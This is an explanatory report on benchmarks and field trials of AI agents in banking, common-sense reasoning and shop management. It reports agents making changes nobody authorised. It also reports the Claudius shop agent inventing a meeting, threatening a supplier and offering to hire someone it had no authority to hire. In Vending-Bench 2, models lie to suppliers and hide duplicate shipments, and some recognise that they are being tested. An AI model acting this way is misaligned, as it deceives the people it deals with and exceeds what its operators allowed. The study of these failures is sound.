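In the older tests, the agent receives the whole policy and a full list of tools at the start. A real company may have hundreds of documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented bank with 698 documents covering accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. Its 97 tasks require an average of 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The agent can use many of the tools only after finding their names in the documents.

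In one task, a customer called Jordan Chen makes four requests in this order:

1. Close a savings account.
2. Open a business account.
3. Close a current account.
4. Open a new savings account.

Carrying them out in that order fails because the bank doesn't open a business account for anyone with a closed account on record. Closing the current account would also leave Chen with only a 12-day-old account, and a new savings account requires one that is at least 14 days old. The agent has to open both new accounts first and explain why to a customer who thinks that closing things first is more logical. As in Blocksworld, the parts of the goal interfere with each other, but here the preconditions are spread across separate documents and the agent has to find them.

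The table shows the best first-attempt result in each of four set-ups at launch in March 2026, and the same model's pass^4 where Shi and colleagues report it.

| What the agent could use | Best model | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a command line | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Only the documents needed for the task | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | 11.9% | not reported |
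| No documents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3% | not reported |

The last row shows that an agent that does very little no longer scores well. The 9.3% means that GPT-5.2 solved 9 of the 97 tasks in all four attempts. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, a 25.5% success rate would have given a pass^4 of about 0.4%. It therefore resembled the consistent agent more than the erratic one, because it solved a small group of tasks dependably and rarely or never solved many others. The highest pass^4 of any agent that had to search was 13.4%, also from GPT-5.2 but with a different search tool.

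Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. Even when given exactly the documents it needed, the best model failed about 60% of the time. When both models searched with a command line, Claude Opus 4.5 found more of the needed material than GPT-5.2 (62% against 46%) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures. About 23% involved poor searching or unwarranted assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed this meant credit cards. Another 14.5% came from products whose terms affect each other, 5% from doing things in the wrong order and 4% from believing the customer too readily. In one of those last cases, many agents paid out a credit when the customer said a dispute had been approved, although the bank's system had just shown that it was still under review. These four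 groups cover less than half of the failures.

With command-line search, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same success rate, but Claude Opus 4.5 took an average of 3 minutes per task and GPT-5.2 took 26, which is longer than most customers would wait in a chat.

### What the stronger agents did differently

Later in 2026, Sierra tested 11 newer models and settings on the same bank and let each choose among several ways to search. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 37.4% of tasks on one attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Its pass^4 was more than twice the 9.3% at launch, so in this case reliability improved by a larger factor than capability did. Some of the gain may come from the wider choice of search tools.

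Sierra read thousands of conversations to see what the stronger agents did differently. Weak agents searched once at the start and relied on what they found, while strong ones searched again when the conversation changed, for example when a customer became angry and the bank had a procedure for that. The strong agents also searched more precisely, with GPT-5.5 making 9.1 searches per task against 19.4 for GPT-5.2.

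The strong agents also stopped when they had done what the customer asked. Many others completed the right actions and then added something that seemed helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a replacement card. The database check counts this as a failure, which seems right when nobody authorised the dispute, although it might look like good service to someone reading the transcript. Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at avoiding these extra actions.

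The best scores have risen further since. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with its own set-up. At the beginning of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%, so even the leading models failed about half of the bank's tasks. Because the set-up is different, some of the 14-point gap between GPT-5.5's score and Qwen's may not reflect progress. The published scores also don't show how often a model solves the same task four times in a row.

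### How closely simulated customers resemble people

Shi and colleagues had experts check 194 conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer, such as giving false identification details. Only four contained a mistake that made the task impossible. This shows that the simulated customer usually follows its instructions, but it could still behave quite unlike a person.

Simulated customers tend to make the agent's work easier. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which grades the customer separately from the agent, gives the example of one that volunteers a phone number when the task was supposed to test whether the agent would ask for it. This kind of mistake barely shows in the agent's score, so developers can easily miss it.

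In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by having 451 people play the customer in all 165 original tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, completing up to 77.8%. As customers, people sent short messages 29% of the time and GPT-4o 1% of the time. People were polite in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%. People also complained more directly when the agent annoyed them.

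A simulated customer can lower the agent's score without being more realistic. Four models trained specially to imitate people brought the agent's success rate below its rate with human customers, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for their role. Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human but reduced its overall resemblance to them.

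The choice of simulated customer can also affect a comparison between agents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the shop's agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's score ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a company reports a gain of a few points, the gain may therefore come from a change of simulator rather than a better agent.

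They then chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, on which the agent had averaged 50% with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. That overall difference is fairly small, but there were larger ones in both directions at individual levels. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Chance explains some of that, because an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes solves. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for that drop, since the agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks and reruns should have drifted up towards that. With three tasks at each level, though, a single unusual task could have had a large effect.

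People's judgements of the conversations also differ from the database check's results. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Errors in the answer key must explain some of these differences. But customers also can't see the database, so they may not know that the agent returned the wrong item, and someone who gets a refund that the policy forbids has reason to be pleased. The airline needs both measures, because the database check protects its policy and records, while customers' judgements may determine whether they come back.

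An average over simulated customers can also hide differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent completed 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after they accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were that age. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

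Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order. The dialect results are a reason to choose those people from all the groups the company serves and to report the agent's success with each group separately.

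## The car wash question and other tests of common sense

A bank can write down its rule that a new savings account requires an existing one at least 14 days old, but nobody writes down that you have to take your car to the car wash to wash it there. In February 2026, a question that depends on this unwritten fact spread across social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

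The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question includes a short distance but not this requirement. Walking is usually the right answer for short distances, such as a trip to a café 50 metres away. A model that follows this pattern gets the car wash question wrong unless it also infers that the car has to be there to get clean.

### One vendor's test of 53 models

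Four days after the post, Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service, published its own test. In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Opper then ran every model ten more times. Five models were right every time (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), 15 were right some of the time and 33 were never right. Overall, 106 of the 530 answers were correct, or 20%.

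Some answers were right for reasons unrelated to needing the car at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the single run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It made the same argument in each of the next ten runs but concluded that the person should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

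Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. GPT-5 did about as well, answering correctly in seven of ten runs. People may not read a one-line poll carefully, so the human figure is probably too low. Opper had a commercial reason to publicise the failures, since it sells tools for adding context to prompts and recommends them in the article, but it also released the data from every run.

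### How distance and the missing car combine

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the distance pulls on the answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose exact probabilities anyone can read, and calculated

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

for distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A positive score favours walking. They did this for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car settled the question, the car wash score would be negative at every distance.

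The two curves had nearly the same shape in every model, and the car wash curve was only somewhat lower. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, and even the car wash score means odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of walking. The model began to favour driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash. So the purpose of the trip had some effect on the model's choice, but only as one factor weighed against distance.

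One model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred to drive to the car wash at every distance. But it only weakly preferred walking even when the trip was for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. In Opper's test, where it had to write out its reasoning, it was right in only one of ten runs.

### Models that are right for the wrong reason

A model could pass the car wash test by always recommending the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 paired everyday choices. One version of each pair has an unstated condition that rules out the tempting answer, and the other removes that condition with a small edit. For example, one pair changes a couch, which needs a vehicle, to a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version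 and the edit reversed the answer.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the answer that satisfies the condition when the condition applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same answer when the condition is removed. Its selectivity is $S = p_A - p_R$. A model that always answers "drive" has $p_A = p_R = 1$, so it has a selectivity of 0, although it would get full marks on an ordinary test. The last column of the table covers the 16 pairs most like the car wash question, in which something has to be at the destination.

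| Model (July 2026) | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Correct when something must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

GPT-5.4 made both kinds of mistake. It missed the condition in more than half of its answers to the car-wash type of question, and in 31% of cases across the whole set it enforced a condition that did not apply. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition but enforced absent ones 18% of the time. An airline agent that made this second mistake would refuse changes that the rules allow. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the pairs were selected based on the same people's agreement.

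*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) tested slightly newer models on 1,145 harder questions. Each asks for a plan or calculation that can't work, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, rejecting the impossible premise in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote questions until a strong model got them wrong and dropped any it still answered correctly.

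How the models failed is more informative than how often they failed. In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but carried on with the task anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked some of the models for the relevant fact outside the task, the models could often supply it. The duplicate-booking tests showed the same gap between knowing a fact and acting on it.

Neither study included Claude Fable or any GPT-6 model, so it is unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 handle such questions in a controlled test.

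### Objections to the question

For at least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, missing information was the smaller part of the problem with the car wash question. Many people had replied that the question is unclear because it doesn't say where the car is. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this by giving the model more information, after it had failed all 20 runs of the question alone. Adding a user profile with the car's model, location and parking status raised its success rate to only 30%. Making it set out the situation and the task before answering raised the rate to 85%, with no new facts about the car.

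It is fair to call the question a trick, since the distance is meant to mislead and did mislead more than a quarter of people. Li and colleagues also wrote 19 scenarios with a strong, medium or weak version of the misleading detail. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 70% with the strong version, 76% with the medium and 84% with the weak. The strength of the detail therefore accounts for many of the errors, but about one answer in six was wrong even with the weak version. People also mention distances, prices and deadlines in ordinary requests, without meaning to trick anyone.

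Opper's test forced a choice between two words, which might have prevented a sensible reply such as "drive, unless the car is already there". But the assistants in the original post could answer freely, as could the models in another of Li and colleagues' tests. Those models averaged 61.5% on questions about something that must be present, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%.

In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times in ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right two times in ten, while the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time. Li and colleagues found that asking four models to think step by step changed their selectivity on CORE-100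 by about 0.01 at most. They did not test giving a reasoning model more time, so Hay may still be right about some of the models.

Another IBM researcher, Marina Danilevsky, says that the example no longer works because models have since learned it from the web. Later training can't explain the five perfect scores in Opper's test, which came out four days after the post. In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still wrongly answered "walk", and 12 answered "drive". Even so, a correct answer from a model trained after February 2026 is weak evidence of common sense, because the question may have been in its training data.

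### A puzzle about siblings

An older puzzle gives better evidence of what happens when a model has already seen the question. Alice has some brothers and some sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also her brother's sister. If she has $M$ sisters, the answer is $M + 1$, however many brothers she has.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked this with four pairs of numbers, none above seven. GPT-4 averaged 48% over the four pairs, but it was right nearly every time with one and almost never with another, though the problem is equally hard with both. The models did well when the researchers kept the numbers but asked how many girls there are in total, which is also $M + 1$. So they could do the addition and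 count Alice as a girl, but they often failed to take her brother's point of view.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, solved almost every version of it, but its accuracy collapsed on a new version with both Alice and a brother called Bob. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle. It went from solving almost none of the originals to solving nearly all of them, but still did poorly on the new version. The researchers can't prove that Claude's training data contained the puzzle, but its results follow the same pattern.

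Reasoning models did better but were still inconsistent. On a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, although it scored 97% on much harder competition mathematics problems. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview varied little when the numbers changed. These models are now old, and the study has no results for the models of late 2026. The method is still useful because changing only irrelevant details can reveal a weakness that a high average hides.

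### SimpleBench and the human baseline

SimpleBench tests a wider range of everyday reasoning. According to *SimpleBench*, a summary of the test by the research group Epoch AI, it has 213 questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. Each question has six possible answers, and each model takes the test five times.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* with 76.4%, and GPT-4o mini was last with 10.7%. Random guessing would score about 17%, so the wrong answers must have misled GPT-4o mini, much as the short distance does in the car wash question. By June 2026, SimpleBench listed Claude Fable at 81.9%. *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by the browser company Tabbit, gives scores as of 8 September of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6%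 for GPT-6 Astra.

The best models now score slightly above the human baseline of 83.7%. But only nine people took the test, answering 25 questions each, so chance alone could move their average by about five points either way, even if those nine were typical. That sample is too small to tell whether people or the best models are ahead. Models have still improved quickly, since the best score was 41.7% when o1-preview led the list.

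### From answering questions to taking actions

The Denver customer's unmentioned flight home is much the same problem as the car wash. An agent has one advantage over a chatbot here, because it can look up the booking and see the return flight. But its scaffold also puts a long set of standing instructions before every request, and these can weaken a fix that works by itself. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Jo's method of setting out the task first on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Used alone, the method produced the right answer to the car wash question in all 100 runs. It did so in none of 20 runs inside one version of a production prompt and in 6 of 20 inside another.

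Finding out whether a good score on such questions predicts sensible actions requires testing the actions, as *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) does. In each of its 205 scenarios, an agent on a simulated iPhone receives a simple request with unstated requirements that it can discover by exploring the phone. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. The agent must connect the earphones, switch the sound to mono so that each person hears both channels, and correct a balance setting that favours the right ear. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent must also restart it.

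One language model simulates the phone and another checks the result against a list of conditions. The agent can't ask the user anything, and it passes only if the result meets every condition. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Agents often failed because they acted without first looking for relevant information, such as a calendar conflict. The test includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so 48.3% is not an estimate of success on ordinary requests.

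Several models took this test as well as Opper's, and some also appear on the SimpleBench leaderboard of November 2025.

| Model | Car wash, correct runs out of 10 | SimpleBench | iPhone scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 76.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | not listed | 30.2% |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 56.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | not listed | 39.5% |
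| GPT-5.2 | 0 | not listed | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 53.2% | 20.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly, but it did as well on the phone tasks as Gemini 3 Pro, which always answered the question correctly. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have similar SimpleBench scores but differ widely in the other two columns. The comparison is rough, because the tests used different reasoning settings and the phone results have a margin of error of about six points. Still, it gives a developer no reason to choose an agent's model by its answer to the car wash question.

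An agent can also do more than the user wanted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the set $A$ of changes that the request authorises. A program records the set $W$ of changes that the agent makes, and any change in $W$ but not in $A$ counts as an unauthorised side effect. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, $A$ contains the reply but not a comment on the internal ticket about the same outage.

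Across 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs counted as successful. The second figure includes runs on 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask before changing anything. These tasks have no goal for the program to check, so it counts every run on them as successful. Agents went ahead on them without asking 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had side effects.

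Side effects occurred in about 22% of runs when the item belonged to something larger, such as a recurring series of meetings, and in 9% when it stood largely alone. The researchers counted an action as a side effect if the agent lacked permission for it, even if it did no harm. That definition is strict, since some users would welcome a comment on the ticket.

Four of these models also took CORE-100, and again the results on the two tests don't match well. GPT-5.4 had side effects in only 7.5% of runs, despite getting fewer than half of the car-wash-type questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 got all of the questions right but had side effects in 13.4% of runs. Kimi K2.5 got 96% right and had side effects in 18.9% of runs. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on both, with all of the questions right and side effects in 5.5% of runs.

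The link between common-sense questions and an agent's actions is therefore weakly tested. Comparing studies that share four or eight models but differ in design can't establish the link or rule it out. A proper test would give the same model two problems with the same unstated condition, one as a question and one as a task with tools, and include versions in which the condition doesn't apply. No such study appears to exist. Until one does, a developer learns more from tests like the phone and office tasks, which record what the agent changed.

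## Language models running a small shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company that ran the butter-delivery test, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude had to combine planning, conversation and common sense for weeks while serving real customers. The phone and office tasks were short, and a mistake in them changed only simulated data. In the shop, a bad order could lose money and leave less cash for the next week. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month or so.

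### What Claude decided and what people did

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The controller was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and staff called the agent Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. For this it had:

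- a web search tool for finding products and suppliers;
- an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical work;
- notes for things like balances and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context;
- Slack, a workplace messaging service, for talking with customers;
- control of the prices at the checkout.

Andon Labs' staff restocked and inspected the shop for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesalers, though Claudius did not know this. The customers and their money were real, but Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, so no outside supplier could receive a foolish order or cheat the shop.

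### The first month

The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

The cubes were a planning failure because Claudius quoted prices before finding out what they would cost. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, though the six cans cost $15 online. It monitored its stock and reordered when items ran low, but it raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free.

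In conversation, Claudius gave in too easily. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes and then into applying them to prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away. When someone asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers, it praised the question and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too quick to agree to discounts. Claudius did refuse when employees tried to get it to order sensitive items and explain how to make harmful substances.

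Claudius failed in stranger ways at grounding and common sense. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March 2025, it invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee said she didn't exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

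When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It went back to normal after it identified the date as 1 April and recorded in its notes a meeting in which security had explained the whole thing as an April Fool's joke. That meeting had not happened either. Claudius had been wrongly told that it was using email when it was on Slack, but Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. The false note did no harm this time, but an agent that depends on its notes can carry an invented fact into later decisions.

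### Required procedures and a supervising agent

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful business. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London.

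Anthropic considers required procedures one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, an order could go like this, with made-up prices for a tungsten cube:

1. Claudius looks up the cost and delivery time before it replies. A supplier charges $70 plus $10 for delivery and needs two weeks.
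2. It quotes $100 and two weeks, where it might earlier have guessed $50 and a few days.
3. It sends a payment link, so the customer pays before the shop orders anything.
4. It asks a person to approve the purchase.

If the customer finds $100 too expensive, the shop loses nothing, whereas it would have lost $30 by selling at the guessed price of $50. Prices rose and waits got longer, but Claudius could now keep its promises.

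These steps differ in how firmly they constrain the agent. The first is an instruction in the prompt, which a persuasive customer might talk the model out of following. The last limits the actions available to the agent. Claudius had no means of paying suppliers itself, so nobody on Slack could persuade it to do so.

The supervising agent was much less useful. Anthropic gave Claudius a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit lost the shop the entire revenue from a sale. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts. Cash ran on the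 same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. In the formal planning tests, a second call to the same model also failed to prevent impossible actions.

Another new agent, Clothius, handled custom products such as T-shirts and stress balls and made a profit on many of them. Anthropic credits this partly to the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

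Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted on a name for the CEO, and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the actual CEO.

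Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

Project Vend doesn't show how much of the improvement in the office came from the better model, because the model, tools and instructions all changed over the same months. Anthropic reports no period in which the old model used the new procedures or the new model worked without them. It also helped that employees grew tired of pressing for discounts and that Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to profit from the cubes.

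Some of the gains would probably have come with either model. A shop that collects payment first can't lose money on a customer who never pays, and an agent that sees what an item cost is less likely to accidentally sell it at a loss. The onion contract is different, because no procedure covered it and the agent had to recognise the problem itself.

### The simulated business

A simulation can hold the tools and instructions fixed and change only the model. Andon Labs had built one, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), before the office shop opened. It gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. The model had to find wholesalers, order by email, and instruct a second agent that stocked the machine, collected cash and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies.

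A formula decides what customers buy. In its simplest form, the expected daily sales of an item are

$$q = b\left(1 + e\,\frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right)m$$

where $b$ is the item's base sales, $p$ its price, $p_0$ a reference price, $e$ the price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price) and $m$ an adjustment for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products. Suppose a can of cola costs the shop $1, and $b = 10$, $p_0 = \$2$, $e = -1.5$ and $m = 1$. At $2, the shop sells 10 cans and makes $10. At $2.40, it sells 7 and makes $9.80. At $1.20, it sells 16 but makes only $3.20. The agent doesn't know these values and has to learn from its sales. GPT-4o mini sold more items than a human player did but made less money, because it set its prices too low.

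Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The table gives the value of the business at the end, including unsold stock.

| Operator | Average | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

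Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average by far, but it increased the value of its business in only three of its five runs. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476, its starting $500 minus twelve daily fees. GPT-4o sold at least 108 items in every run but averaged only $335, so an agent that fails completely in its first weeks can lose less than one that trades badly for months.

Many of the failed runs began with the same small error. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, discovered that it was still being charged $2 a day, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice, although the goods had arrived.

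Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models failed because their memory had filled up. The average day sales stopped had almost no correlation (0.17) with the day memory filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

The human comparison is weak because it is based on one person who played for five hours. That person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they played, which is plausible but untested.

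### Higher balances and dishonest methods

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 (±$1,074), followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (±$2,094). The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices, whereas the models of early 2025 had become less active as the months passed.

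Changing only the model can make a large difference. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 had $35 left at the end of the simulated year and Grok 4.7 had $10,537. This makes it likely that the newer Claude models contributed to the improvement in the office shop, although the simulation, unlike the office shop, has no customers who spend months on Slack trying to get free tungsten.

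Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422 despite its high score on SimpleBench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times the best model's result, though no person has earned that amount in the simulation.

A bank balance also doesn't show how the agent made the money. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with several vending sites, notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Andon Labs read the models' emails and reasoning and found a good deal of dishonesty. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments,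 and it refused most refunds.

The researchers counted a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context or its reasoning showed that it made the number up on purpose. The instructions may encourage lying, because they tell the model that only its bank balance counts. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so a high score doesn't require lying.

Some models can tell that they are in a test, which makes it harder to say what they would do with real suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details of the original paper, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, and it ranked twelfth. A model that thinks its customers are fictional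 might treat them less carefully than real ones, or more carefully because someone is watching.

### Real businesses in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna chooses the products and prices at Andon Market, a shop that sells games, books and household goods. In April, Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported the shop's most visible stock problem, an excess of candles. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to an account on Slashdot.

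Luna also manages people. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how it dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and had to be reminded of it before it dismissed the worker. The dismissal may have been fair, but workers can't rely on a policy that their manager doesn't remember. Andon Labs limits the harm by employing the staff itself and guaranteeing their pay (Fortune, 2026).

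In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café where people make and serve the coffee. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of its first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff said the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Both orders showed a lack of common sense, and the baristas put the results on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. New cafés often lose money at first, so it is hard to judge Mona's long-term prospects from these few weeks.

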